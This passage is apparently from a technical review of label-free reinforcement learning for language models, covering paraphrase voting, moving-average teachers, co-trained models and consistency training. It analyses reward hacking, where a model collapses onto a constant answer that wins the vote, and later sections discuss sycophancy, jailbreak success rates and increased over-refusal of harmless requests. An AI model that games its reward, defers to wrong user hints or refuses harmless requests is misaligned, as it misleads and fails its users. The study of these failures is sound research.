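On GSM8K, single-view voting reached 89.76 per cent with the original questions, 91.51 with the paraphrases and 93.48 with both. Co-rewarding-I reached 93.70. Adding the paraphrases as extra questions thus produced 3.7 points of Co-rewarding-I's 3.9-point lead over single-view voting on the originals. The remaining 0.2 points amount to three questions out of 1,319.

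Co-rewarding-I did better than all three variants on most benchmarks, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that swapping labels is important for avoiding collapse and that extra data alone does not solve the problem. Final scores cannot establish this if they come from checkpoints chosen before a collapse. That requires comparing the training curves of Co-rewarding-I and the combined run. If the combined run collapsed on MATH and Co-rewarding-I did not, the swap would explain the difference.

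One figure in the August 2025 ablation table is also wrong. It lists Co-rewarding-I's IFEval score as 59.95, but in the main table that is its MMLU-Pro score, and its IFEval score is 55.79. Co-rewarding-I therefore led single-view voting in instruction following by 4 points, not 8.

### Weaker rewriting models

Zhang and colleagues repeated the MATH training of Qwen3-8B-Base with paraphrases from two models smaller than Qwen3-32B.

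| Rewriting model | Usable paraphrases | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 7,498 | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7,477 | 79.2 | 92.7 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,060 | 78.2 | 87.4 | 49.3 |
| None (single-view voting) | – | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 |

When the rewriter was the same size as the trained model, Co-rewarding-I still outperformed single-view voting on GSM8K and AMC but did slightly worse on MATH-500. The method can therefore work without a much larger rewriter, although the benefit is less consistent.

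Qwen3-1.7B produced a usable paraphrase for only 2,060 of the problems (27 per cent), and Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower scores largely to this loss of data. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because the quality of the paraphrases probably changed too. Training on the same 2,060 problems with paraphrases by Qwen3-32B would show which mattered more. The comparison reports only scores, so it does not show whether worse paraphrases make collapse happen sooner.

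### Do more varied paraphrases explain the stability?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that Co-rewarding-I works better on MATH because the paraphrases of MATH problems differ more from the originals. The table compares the changes in style scores on MATH with those on DAPO-14k.

| Property | MATH | DAPO-14k |
|---|---|---|
| Background richness | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| Vocabulary complexity | 4.8% | 2.0% |
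| Sentence complexity | 9.1% | 4.2% |

The idea is plausible, because swapping matters only when the two votes differ. But these scores measure whether the paraphrases are richer or more complex on average, not how different two wordings are. If half of the paraphrases were much simpler than the originals and half much more complex, the average change could be zero even though every question had changed. A story about a contractor can also be very different from one about a hired man without being any more complex.

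Background richness is the score closest to the instruction to invent a new scenario, and it barely differs between the two datasets. Some MATH paraphrases are also very similar to the originals. In one of the paper's examples, Karen drives 165 miles between 9:40 a.m. and 1:20 p.m., and the problem asks for her average speed. The paraphrase calls her "a traveler" and keeps the times, the distance and the question. A model that miscalculates the time between 9:40 and 1:20 would probably do so in both versions.

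Problem difficulty is a simpler explanation than paraphrasing, because a constant answer wins more easily on harder problems like those in DAPO-14k. Shafayat and colleagues found that single-view voting collapsed sooner on DAPO than on MATH, and DAPO-14k is a processed version of DAPO. If the second wording only postponed collapse, runs could still be stable on MATH and collapse on DAPO-14k, as they did here.

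Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the problems fixed and changing only the paraphrases. They would rewrite MATH once with synonyms and once with a new scenario for each problem, then train a separate copy of the same model on each version until it collapsed. If variety matters, the run with synonyms should collapse first. The share of problems on which the two votes disagree at the start would also measure variety more directly than the complexity scores, if the paraphrases keep the correct answers unchanged.

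### More consistent answers, fewer solved problems

Label-free methods can also train on the test questions themselves, as TTRL does. Zhang and colleagues tried this on the 83 AMC problems. They measured how reliably the model solved the problems by its average accuracy over 64 answers (avg@64), and how many it could solve at all by the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the 64 (pass@64).

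| Model | Method | avg@64 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before training | 17.32 | 75.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Single-view voting | 44.35 | 85.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Co-rewarding-I | 45.76 | 73.49 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Before training | 20.97 | 86.75 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Single-view voting | 51.36 | 85.54 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Co-rewarding-I | 53.58 | 84.34 |

With Qwen2.5-7B, Co-rewarding-I produced slightly more reliable answers than single-view voting but solved fewer problems. It found a correct answer to 61 of the 83 problems, compared with 71 for single-view voting and 63 for the untrained model. With Qwen3-8B-Base, Co-rewarding-I and single-view voting differed by only one problem.

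The pattern also appears with fewer answers per problem. Zhang and colleagues measured the average and the pass rate at 8, 16, 32 and 64 answers on each model. Co-rewarding-I had the best average in all eight comparisons but never the best pass rate. At 64 answers, its pass rate was the lowest of the five trained methods on both models.

Sharpening would produce this effect, which matters for collapse because a correct answer can win a later vote only if the model still produces it. Paraphrase voting does not appear to preserve these rare answers, and with Qwen2.5-7B it may have removed more of them than single-view voting did.

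The experiment is not a good test of whether paraphrase voting prevents collapse, however. He and colleagues found that single-view voting stayed stable with training sets of 32 and 128 problems, so it would probably have stayed stable on 83 problems without paraphrases.

The test-time results also changed between the two versions of the paper. In the August 2025 version, Qwen2.5-7B reached an avg@64 of 19.86 with single-view voting and 24.34 with Co-rewarding-I. In the ICLR version, they reached 44.35 and 45.76. The scores before training are identical in both versions, so the change probably comes from a difference in training. Single-view voting improved by more than 24 points, and the lead of Co-rewarding-I shrank from 4.5 points to 1.4. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the lead shrank from 7.0 points to 2.2.

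Changes in the training setup thus had a much larger effect than using two wordings instead of one. All of these runs come from the group that proposed the method. An independent replication would need to train the same model on DAPO-14k with single-view voting, with single-view voting on both wordings, and with swapped votes. All three would need the same KL penalty and several random seeds, and each run would need to continue until it collapses or has lasted several times as long as the single-view runs.

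## Labels from a slower teacher or from other models

Paraphrase voting changes which wording the label comes from, but the model being trained still produces every label, so the feedback loop of single-view voting returns once the two votes agree. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) derives, as He and colleagues do, that this loop makes the model certain of its most likely answer.

Several methods make the labels less dependent on the learner's current outputs by taking them from a *teacher*, which may be a slowly updated copy of the learner or a separate model. Another method adds labels from earlier rounds to the current vote. None of these methods needs an answer key, but each can fail if the source of the labels starts making the same mistakes as the learner.

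### A teacher that trails the learner

Zhang and colleagues call their teacher method Co-rewarding-II. It uses a single wording of each question. The learner generates eight rollouts, the teacher generates another eight, and the teacher's most common answer becomes the label for the learner's rollouts. GRPO updates only the learner. At each training step, the teacher's weights move slightly toward the learner's:

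new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × learner

The teacher in Co-rewarding-II is an exponential moving average of the learner. The idea comes from image-recognition methods such as BYOL and DINO, in which a network learns from a slowly changing copy of itself. The teacher takes up no extra memory, because Co-rewarding-II uses the reference model that GRPO already stores for the KL penalty. The penalty therefore measures the learner's distance from the moving teacher rather than from the starting model.

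The averaging weight α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 along a cosine curve. (The printed formula runs from 0.9901 to 1, which makes little difference here.) If the learner stopped changing, the teacher would cover half the distance to it in about 69 steps with α = 0.99 and about 6,900 steps with α = 0.9999. The table shows what the teacher consists of at the end of a 330-step run, the longest that Zhang and colleagues report.

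| Origin of the weights | Share of the final teacher |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 19% |
| Learner, steps 1–100 | 29% |
| Learner, steps 101–230 | 44% |
| Learner, steps 231–330 | 8% |

If the learner began to collapse in the last 100 steps, the teacher would have picked up little of the damage by the end of the run. The share of the teacher's weights that comes from those steps does not translate directly into a share of its behaviour, but the teacher's lag behind the learner is long compared with the run.

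Besides slowing the loop down, the lag changes what the learner gains by hacking. If the teacher still gives sensible answers, a learner that answers 1 more often loses reward, and GRPO pushes it back toward the teacher's answers as long as some of its rollouts differ from one another.

A slower teacher does not prevent the constant answer, however. In the earlier calculation, 1 could win the vote on a hard question with only about 14 per cent of the rollouts, because the other answers were scattered. If the learner has a mild tendency to answer 1, the teacher picks up some of it and may then label the hardest questions with 1. The schedule makes this easiest early on, since about 60 per cent of the teacher's weights come from the learner by step 100. If both models ended up answering 1 to everything, neither could correct the other.

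### Stable labels on DAPO-14k

Co-rewarding-II stayed stable on DAPO-14k, where paraphrase voting collapsed. Zhang and colleagues report that the accuracy of the teacher's labels rose steadily during training. The table gives MATH-500 accuracy after training on DAPO-14k. In the frozen-teacher variant, the teacher keeps its starting weights.

| Model | Before training | True answers | Single-view voting | Frozen teacher | Co-rewarding-II |
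|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 72.4 | 86.6 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.2 | 83.6 | 73.4 | – | 77.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 39.2 | 49.4 | 42.8 | 45.0 | 49.8 |

A frozen teacher breaks the loop completely, because the learner cannot alter the labels. But the labels cannot improve either, and their accuracy stayed nearly flat. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 2.6 points lower with the frozen teacher than with the moving one, and Llama scored 4.8 points lower. On MATH, the losses were 1.6 and 2.8 points. The moving teacher does better because averaging passes the learner's progress on to it, but the same averaging could later pass on the learner's errors.

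Avoiding collapse also did not make the harder dataset more useful. Switching from MATH to DAPO-14k raised the three models' MATH-500 scores by 2.4 to 5.0 points when they trained on true answers, but changed them by at most 0.2 points with Co-rewarding-II. The teacher is probably wrong more often on competition problems, so the learner learns less from them.

Paraphrase voting and Co-rewarding-II were both stable in training on MATH, but Co-rewarding-II scored slightly lower on MATH-500 with all six models, by 0.7 points on average. The slower teacher helped where paraphrase voting collapsed.

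The slower teacher may also preserve more of the model's rare correct answers. In the test-time experiment on 83 AMC problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 73 at least once in 64 attempts after training with Co-rewarding-II, compared with 61 after paraphrase voting. Its average accuracy was lower with Co-rewarding-II, at 41.6 per cent against 45.8. Qwen3-8B-Base showed the same trade-off. Co-rewarding-II seems to sharpen the model less, though a method that only learned more slowly would produce a similar result.

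### What the second wording adds to a teacher

Co-rewarding-III combines the teacher with swapped paraphrase labels. The teacher answers both wordings, and its vote on each wording labels the learner's rollouts on the other. The table shows Co-rewarding-III's scores minus Co-rewarding-II's, in percentage points.

| Training set | Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Qwen3-8B-Base | +0.6 | −1.4 | +0.6 |
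| MATH | Qwen3-4B-Base | +0.6 | +1.9 | +2.9 |
| MATH | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +1.8 | +0.6 | +2.9 |
| DAPO-14k | Qwen3-8B-Base | +1.0 | −1.7 | −0.6 |
| DAPO-14k | Qwen3-4B-Base | +1.4 | −1.4 | +0.5 |
| DAPO-14k | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | −1.2 | −1.7 | +2.1 |

The average change is +0.7 on MATH-500, −0.6 on GSM8K and +1.4 on AMC. On DAPO-14k, adding the second wording to the teacher raised MATH-500 accuracy by 0.4 points on average, while adding the teacher to paraphrase voting raised it by 3.7. The second comparison is less clean because the teacher variants also used a weaker KL penalty. Even so, most of the benefit on the harder data seems to come from the teacher.

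The small gains from adding a second wording may come from training on more rollouts rather than from swapping labels between wordings. Co-rewarding-III trains on sixteen learner rollouts per question, while Co-rewarding-II trains on eight. A fair control would have the teacher label each wording by its own vote, but the main ablations do not include one. Swapping also brings back the risk of a faulty paraphrase, which gives both wordings a false label however good the teacher is.

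### Two models that label each other

A teacher built from the learner's own weights starts with all of the learner's systematic errors. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) instead trains two models side by side, usually from different developers. Each model samples twelve rollouts per question, and its majority answer becomes the other model's label. The models share no weights and influence each other only through these labels.

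Before any training, Yang and colleagues had each model answer 500 MATH problems once and measured how much the models' errors overlapped. They used Cohen's κ, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they match perfectly.

| Pair | κ | Exactly one right | Both wrong | Same wrong answer |
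|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, two samples | 0.58 | 19.0% | 25.4% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B | 0.51 | 24.2% | 30.2% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 | 29.4% | 28.6% | 1.8% |

The last column matters most because a label does harm when it matches the learner's own mistake. When two samples were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 20 per cent of the time if both came from Qwen2.5-7B, and 6 per cent of the time if one came from Qwen2.5-7B and the other from Llama-3.1-8B.

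The κ of 0.42 understates how correlated the two models are, because single samples vary at random. Even when compared with itself, Qwen scores only 0.58 and Llama 0.51. The standard correction divides 0.42 by the geometric mean of those two scores, giving about 0.77. Models from different developers therefore find largely the same problems hard, though they tend to get them wrong in different ways. Majority votes average out much of the random variation, so the votes used in training are probably more correlated than the single samples.

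Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about two models that label data for each other, assuming two possible answers and equal learning rates. Each model's probability of giving the right answer goes to 1 if the two starting probabilities add up to more than 1, and to 0 if they add up to less. The earlier toy model of swapped paraphrases has the same boundary, but it had to assume separate parameters for the two views. Here the two models do have separate parameters.

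In one example, one model gives the right answer with probability 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.2 on the rest, and the other model has these probabilities reversed. Each model would end up right on half of the questions if trained alone, but on all of them if the two models labelled questions for each other, because 0.9 + 0.2 exceeds 1.

The result depends heavily on those numbers. With 0.8 and 0.1 instead, each model trained alone would still get half of the questions right, but if the models trained on each other's labels, both would get every question wrong. Under the theorem, training on each other's labels enlarges the set of starting points that lead both models to the right answer, as the paper emphasises, but it also enlarges the set that leads both to the wrong answer by the same amount.

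### Gains from a second model

Yang and colleagues trained on MATH problems of levels 3 to 5. In their full method, Co-RL+, one model reads the original questions and the other reads paraphrases by DeepSeek-R1. All 300 paraphrases they checked kept the correct answer, so DeepSeek-R1 probably changes the answer in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. The table gives the average accuracy on seven benchmarks in mathematics, code and science.

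| Model | Before training | True answers | Single-view voting | Co-rewarding-II | Co-RL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.4 | 47.3 | 45.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7 | 43.0 | 43.1 | 41.8 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 57.9 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7 | 47.1 | 46.1 | 46.6 | 47.7 |

This is also a test of Co-rewarding-II by a different group. The method beat single-view voting with the two larger models and lost to it with the two smaller ones. The experiment used MATH, so it is not evidence about the method's stability on DAPO-14k.

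Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both collapsed late in training with single-view voting but stayed stable when trained on each other's labels. By the end, each model in the pair scored about 22 points higher on MATH-500 than its single-view counterpart. Co-RL+ leads by only 2.0 and 4.6 points on that benchmark in the results table, so the table's single-view scores probably come from checkpoints saved before the collapse.

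Training two models takes twice as much computation as training one. To control for this, the researchers trained both models separately with single-view voting and then let each pair vote on the test questions. The pairs that had trained on each other's labels scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher, so the extra computation does not explain the gain.

The gain was larger when the two models agreed less. At the end of training, the votes of two copies of the same model agreed on 79.8 per cent of questions, those of models from different families on 68.4 per cent, and those of the Co-RL+ pairs on 60.4 per cent. Across twelve runs, disagreement correlated with the improvement over single-view voting (r = 0.88). But the runs came from only four models under three designs, so another difference between the designs could explain the pattern.

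Adding paraphrases to a second source of labels again made little difference. Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.2 per cent when it trained with Llama and both models read the original questions, and 58.3 per cent with Co-RL+, which adds paraphrases.

A weaker model can still provide useful labels for a stronger one. Qwen2.5-7B reached 55.8 per cent when Qwen2.5-3B served only as its teacher, and 57.4 per cent when the two models labelled for each other. As in the comparison with a frozen teacher, the labels helped more when the model producing them improved during training.

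Two separate models can still collapse together. A model that drifts toward answering 1 loses reward as long as its partner's labels differ, which should limit the drift. But once all twelve of its rollouts end in 1, the partner's labels can no longer correct it. Its own labels then reward the partner for every rollout that ends in 1, which could cause the partner to collapse too.

### Pooling the votes of four models

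In *Co-RL*, a model has no part in choosing its own label. *Wisdom of the Crowd* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning from coevolutionary collective feedback (RLCCF), which pools the votes of four models and gives them all the same label, so each model contributes to the label used to score it. Each model samples sixteen rollouts, and each rollout's vote is weighted by the model's *self-consistency*, the share of its rollouts that end in its most common answer.

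The weighting relies on self-consistent models being right more often. On MATH-500, the correlation between self-consistency and accuracy ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 for the four models. In training, weighting improved each model's average accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points over an unweighted vote.

The weighting also gives a collapsed model more influence. Suppose one model gives the answer 1 in all sixteen rollouts, while the other three each give the right answer in eight and scatter their remaining votes. The right answer gets 24 votes to 16, but the collapsed model's votes count fully and the others' count half, so the answer 1 wins by 16 points to 12. The three sound models would win an unweighted vote if each gave the right answer in more than a third of its rollouts, but with the weights each needs more than 58 per cent.

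Yuan and colleagues trained on 700 MATH problems. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, and the last row gives the accuracy of a joint vote by all four models.

| Model | Before training | Single-view voting | RLCCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9 | 40.3 | 40.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 33.0 | 37.0 | 38.5 |
| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | 34.5 | 39.7 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.7 | 24.0 | 25.5 |
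| Joint vote | 48.7 | 48.1 | 50.9 |

Two of the four models gained almost nothing over single-view voting. The joint vote improved more, by 2.8 points. In one example, the separately trained models had each become confident in a different answer and their joint vote was wrong, while the models trained together had settled on the right answer.

The theoretical argument for RLCCF assumes that the models' biases are independent and average out to zero. Yuan and colleagues consider this reasonable because the models come from different developers and learned from different data, but they did not measure it. The overlap between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in the *Co-RL* tests is evidence against it, since both are among RLCCF's four models. Adding more models would not remove a misconception that most of them share.

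The experiment is also a weak test of whether pooling prevents collapse, because single-view voting did not collapse in this setting either. Label accuracy was still higher and steadier with RLCCF. Training on self-certainty did fail, reducing Llama's MATH-500 accuracy from 48.9 to 3.2 per cent.

### Labels from earlier rounds

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, use the learner's own past as a second source of labels. They train judge models, which compare two responses to a request, write a critique and choose the better response. A choice of the first response counts as −1 and a choice of the second as +1. The label for a pair of responses is the sign of this sum:

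average choice in the current eight rollouts + average of the earlier labels for the same pair

The earlier labels include one from the starting model. If the sum is 0, the pair has no label and gives no reward for either choice.

Suppose the starting model labels a pair +1, and in the first round of training seven of the eight rollouts choose −1. The current average is −0.75 and the stored average is +1, so their sum is positive and the label stays +1. Even a unanimous vote for −1 would only bring the sum to 0. After a unanimous vote, the stored average would be 0.5, and at least seven of the next eight rollouts would have to choose −1 to reverse the label.

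If the method stores one label per pass through the data, the starting model's choice will decide most labels throughout a four-pass run. Later labels mostly repeat the early ones, so the early labels keep their influence, although Liang and colleagues argue that it fades as labels accumulate. The method therefore behaves much like a frozen teacher. A judge that learned always to prefer the second response would lose reward on every pair that the starting model had labelled −1, but so would a judge that corrected the starting model's mistakes on the pairs it had mislabelled.

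Labels with memory raised Qwen3-8B's average score on five benchmarks from 70.9 to 72.2 per cent, while single-view voting raised it to 71.7. Qwen3-4B rose from 68.6 to 70.3 per cent with memory and to 69.5 with single-view voting. Adding a reward for critiques that resemble the judge's other critiques of the same pair brought the 8B model to 73.5 per cent and the 4B model to 71.0. This bonus also rewards agreement, and it accounts for more than half of the full method's lead over single-view voting with Qwen3-8B. Single-view voting improved both models, so these scores do not show that memory prevented a collapse. Choosing between two responses also differs from solving open problems, where a wrong answer can take many forms.

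### How long the runs lasted

| Method | Longest run | Questions processed, counting repeats | Single-view voting in the same setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-rewarding-II | 330 steps | About 42,000 | Collapsed |
| Co-RL (language models) | Under 200 steps | At most 25,000 per model | Collapsed |
| RLCCF | About 260 steps | 2,100 | Did not collapse |

The upper limit for Co-RL is based on two passes through the data, with 128 questions per step and a training set of at most 12,500 problems, the whole of MATH. In the first two rows, training stayed stable for longer with labels from other sources than with the learner's own votes, which is good evidence that such labels delay collapse. But He and colleagues' best-tuned single-view run processed about 64,000 questions before it collapsed, more than any of these runs.

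Co-rewarding-II could be tested harder without a longer run by holding α at 0.99 throughout. The learner's last 100 steps would then supply about 63 per cent of the final teacher's weights instead of 8 per cent. If training on DAPO-14k still stayed stable for 330 steps, the schedule that nearly freezes the teacher in the second half of the run could no longer explain the teacher's stability.

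## Fine-tuning on the answer given to another version of the prompt

The methods described so far use a borrowed answer to score the model's own rollouts. A trainer can instead fine-tune the model to reproduce the borrowed answer. This still pushes the model toward the target answer when every rollout misses it, whereas GRPO would provide no learning signal. When the target is a full response, the loss also covers the reasoning, so it penalizes the model for writing nonsense before the final answer.

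A trainer can fine-tune a model to answer each of two prompts the way it answered the other. If the trainer knows which prompt is more likely to get a good answer, they can instead train the model to give that prompt's answer to the other prompt.

### Prompts that teach each other

Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, trained a model to give the same label under different task templates. One template might ask whether a review is positive or negative, and another whether it is good or bad. For each unlabelled example, the method picks pairs of templates i and j and minimises

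L = −Σ q_i(y) · log p_j(y)

where the sum runs over the possible labels y, q_i(y) is the probability of y under template i, and p_j(y) is its probability under template j. The update treats q_i as a constant, so only the prediction under j moves. Every template is the teacher in some pairs and the student in others. The targets come from the current model and therefore change throughout training.

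This loss uses the teacher's whole distribution, unlike a majority vote. Suppose one template gives "yes" a probability of 75 per cent and another gives it 40. Training moves each probability toward the other, and if the two templates had separate parameters, they would meet at about 59 per cent and stop. Training on a majority vote would keep pushing both toward certainty.

Zhou and colleagues applied the method to T0, a language model already trained to follow prompts for many tasks. The 3-billion-parameter version improved on 9 of 11 datasets. The largest gain was on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy rose from 64.6 to 75.2 per cent. However, the researchers had tuned the training settings on RTE's labelled validation set.

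When the model was trained to match its own predictions for the same template instead of a different one, accuracy on RTE reached only 64.9 per cent. This supports using a second prompt, but the baseline is weak. Training a model on the probabilities it already gives for a template changes almost nothing, whereas single-view voting at least sharpens its predictions.

### Agreement beyond chance

The loss is also low if the model gives every example the same label with full confidence. Besides holding the teacher's prediction constant, Zhou and colleagues used two guards against this. The first was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, here about 1.7 million. The second was a rule for choosing a checkpoint without labels, based on Fleiss' kappa:

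κ = (P − P_e) ÷ (1 − P_e)

P is the share of template pairs that agree, averaged over examples. P_e is the agreement expected if each template picked labels at random in proportion to their overall frequencies.

Suppose two templates agree on 90 of 100 examples and use "yes" and "no" equally often. Then P is 0.9, P_e is 0.5 and κ is 0.8. Now suppose the model drifts until both templates answer "yes" on 98 examples and disagree on the other two. Agreement rises to 0.98, but P_e rises to 0.9802, so κ falls to about −0.01. Zhou and colleagues kept the last checkpoint before κ began to decline steadily.

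The table shows how much each guard contributed. In COPA, the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event. In WIC, it decides whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and in WSC, it identifies what a pronoun refers to.

| Training of T0-3B | RTE | COPA | WIC | WSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 78.0 | 50.3 | 69.2 |
| All weights, final checkpoint | 59.6 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 36.5 |
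| LoRA, final checkpoint | 54.0 | 82.7 | 50.0 | 36.5 |
| All weights, checkpoint chosen by κ | 75.8 | 80.0 | 54.6 | 71.2 |
| LoRA, checkpoint chosen by κ | 75.2 | 82.7 | 55.4 | 58.3 |

Training all the weights to the end collapsed the model on almost every dataset. LoRA prevented this on some datasets, and stopping early recovered most of the remaining losses.

On WSC with LoRA, κ rose from 0.26 to 0.46 while accuracy fell by 11 points. Kappa penalises giving every example the same label, but it rewards agreement on a particular example whether the shared answer is right or wrong. A checkpoint from the same run beat the untrained model, but finding it required labels.

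Lang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) returned to two-classifier co-training in *Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models*. Their two views came from different models rather than different wordings of a prompt. One classifier used a prompted model, either GPT-3 or T0, and the other used the internal representations of DeBERTa, a much smaller language model. Over five rounds, each classifier trained on the other's most confident labels, starting with half of the data and adding another tenth of the data each round.

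They used two methods to keep the model from giving every example the same label. When ranking examples by a model's confidence, they assumed that every label covered at least 1 per cent of the data and selected examples separately for each label. Within a round, they chose the checkpoint with the best *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies for each label, on held-out pseudo-labels. On a two-label task, a model that always gives the majority label has a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent, however common that label is.

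With T0, accuracy on RTE rose from 68.9 to 87.0 per cent, close to the 90.6 per cent from training on true labels. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 56.4 to 49.1 per cent. Lang and colleagues explain the failure by adding the error rates for the two true labels. Random guessing would give a total of 1, and learning requires a total below that. On BoolQ the total was 0.93 after the first round of training and soon rose to 0.98, so the guards were being applied to labels that contained almost no information.

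### Copying the answer from a cleaner prompt

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, made the teaching one-directional. Their problem was *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. The version of a question without the user's opinion is then the obvious teacher. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) samples a response y to the clean prompt before training starts and fine-tunes the model to produce y after the prompt with the opinion added. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives a compact form of the loss, which for one pair of prompts is

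L = −log π_θ(y | prompt with hint), with y sampled from π_0(· | clean prompt)

Here π_0 is the starting model and π_θ is the model in training. The target never changes.

In the earlier problem about a cyclist's average speed, the options are (A) 40, which is correct, and (B) 45. Suppose the model answers A in 80 per cent of its responses to the clean question, but in only 35 per cent when the user adds "I think the answer is B". BCT samples one response to the clean question, most likely a correct calculation ending in A, and trains the model to give that response to the hinted question. The loss on the letter A starts at −ln 0.35, or 1.05, and falls to 0.22 if the probability of A reaches 80 per cent.

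Over many such samples, the loss is lowest when the model gives the hinted question the same mix of answers as the clean one, 80 per cent A and 20 per cent B. BCT therefore removes the errors the hint adds but leaves the model's original mistakes. Swapping labels in both directions, as paraphrase voting does, would be worse here because the hinted version's majority answer, B, would become the label for the clean question.

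Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 such pairs, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions that the same model had answered. The hint named a random option, so it was sometimes right. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pointed to it. When the user suggested the answer, this difference fell from 23 to 3 percentage points on new tasks. In a control model trained on clean prompts with clean responses, it fell only to 16.

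Training on users' suggestions also reduced the average excess across eight kinds of bias that the training data did not contain, such as misleading examples in the prompt. The excess fell from 43 to 27 points, compared with 38 for the control. The method removed 37 per cent of this bias when the wording of the hint varied in training, but only about 20 per cent when the wording was always the same.

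Two of their negative results concern the choice of views. BCT barely changed the model's sensitivity to the order in which it saw two options, and no clean version of that prompt exists because the options must appear in some order. Training the model to ignore a user's opinion also did not make its answers more consistent across paraphrases. Chua and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases per question with GPT-4, checked by hand that the correct answer stayed the same, and measured the spread of the model's answers, which was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 after it.

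### Matching activations instead of words

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a method that acts inside the network. Activation consistency training (ACT) records the model's internal state as it reads the clean prompt, then trains the model to reach the same state on the altered one. Its loss is

L = average over t and l of ‖h_θ(altered prompt, t, l) − h_0(clean prompt, t, l)‖²

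where h(·, t, l) is the vector of activations at token t after layer l, h_0 comes from the starting model and h_θ from the model in training. The loss covers only the prompt, and only the final stretch of tokens that both versions share. In the cyclist example with the hint placed first, this stretch would be the question and its options. ACT has no target answer, but it still copies a clean state that leads to a wrong answer.

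The table gives the results for sycophancy. The first three columns of numbers show how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user suggested. The last three show accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, when the user didn't suggest an answer.

| Model | Avoids hint, before | ACT | BCT | MMLU, before | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 58.6 | 61.6 |
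| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 87.8 | 89.1 |

The two methods did about equally well. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already hard to sway, the gains were small, and both methods slightly lowered MMLU accuracy.

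The two methods differed more on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model complies. BCT cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent, while ACT cut it only to 52.2. But BCT also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked dangerous. On one test of such requests, the share the model answered fell from 98.1 per cent to 73.1 with BCT and to 95.2 with ACT.

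For the jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused in their plain form. They warn that without this filter, the method could make a model consistently unsafe. Although BCT doesn't need an answer key, it needs evidence that the model's behaviour on the clean prompt is good.

### Correct hints lose their influence too

Later work enforced consistency in other places. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) introduced one variant that matches attention patterns (AttCT) and another that matches hidden states in the feed-forward layers. Rate matching (RMCT) uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the hinted option about as often with the hint as without it.

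Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT, using the same 1,213 questions for each method. All four methods made the models follow wrong hints less. Earlier tests had measured only this effect, but Gupta and colleagues also gave the models correct hints. On questions that a model got wrong without a hint, training reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. The reduction for correct hints ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the reduction for wrong hints.

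The training data help to explain this. The hint was correct in 239 of the training questions, but Gemma's clean answer differed from it on 144 of them and Llama's on 114. On these questions, BCT trained the model to repeat its own wrong answer instead of giving the correct one.

The improvement also depended on the hint's position in the prompt. In training, every hint came before the question. When the hint came at the very end of the prompt instead, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of its harmful influence, and BCT made Llama slightly easier to mislead than it was before training.

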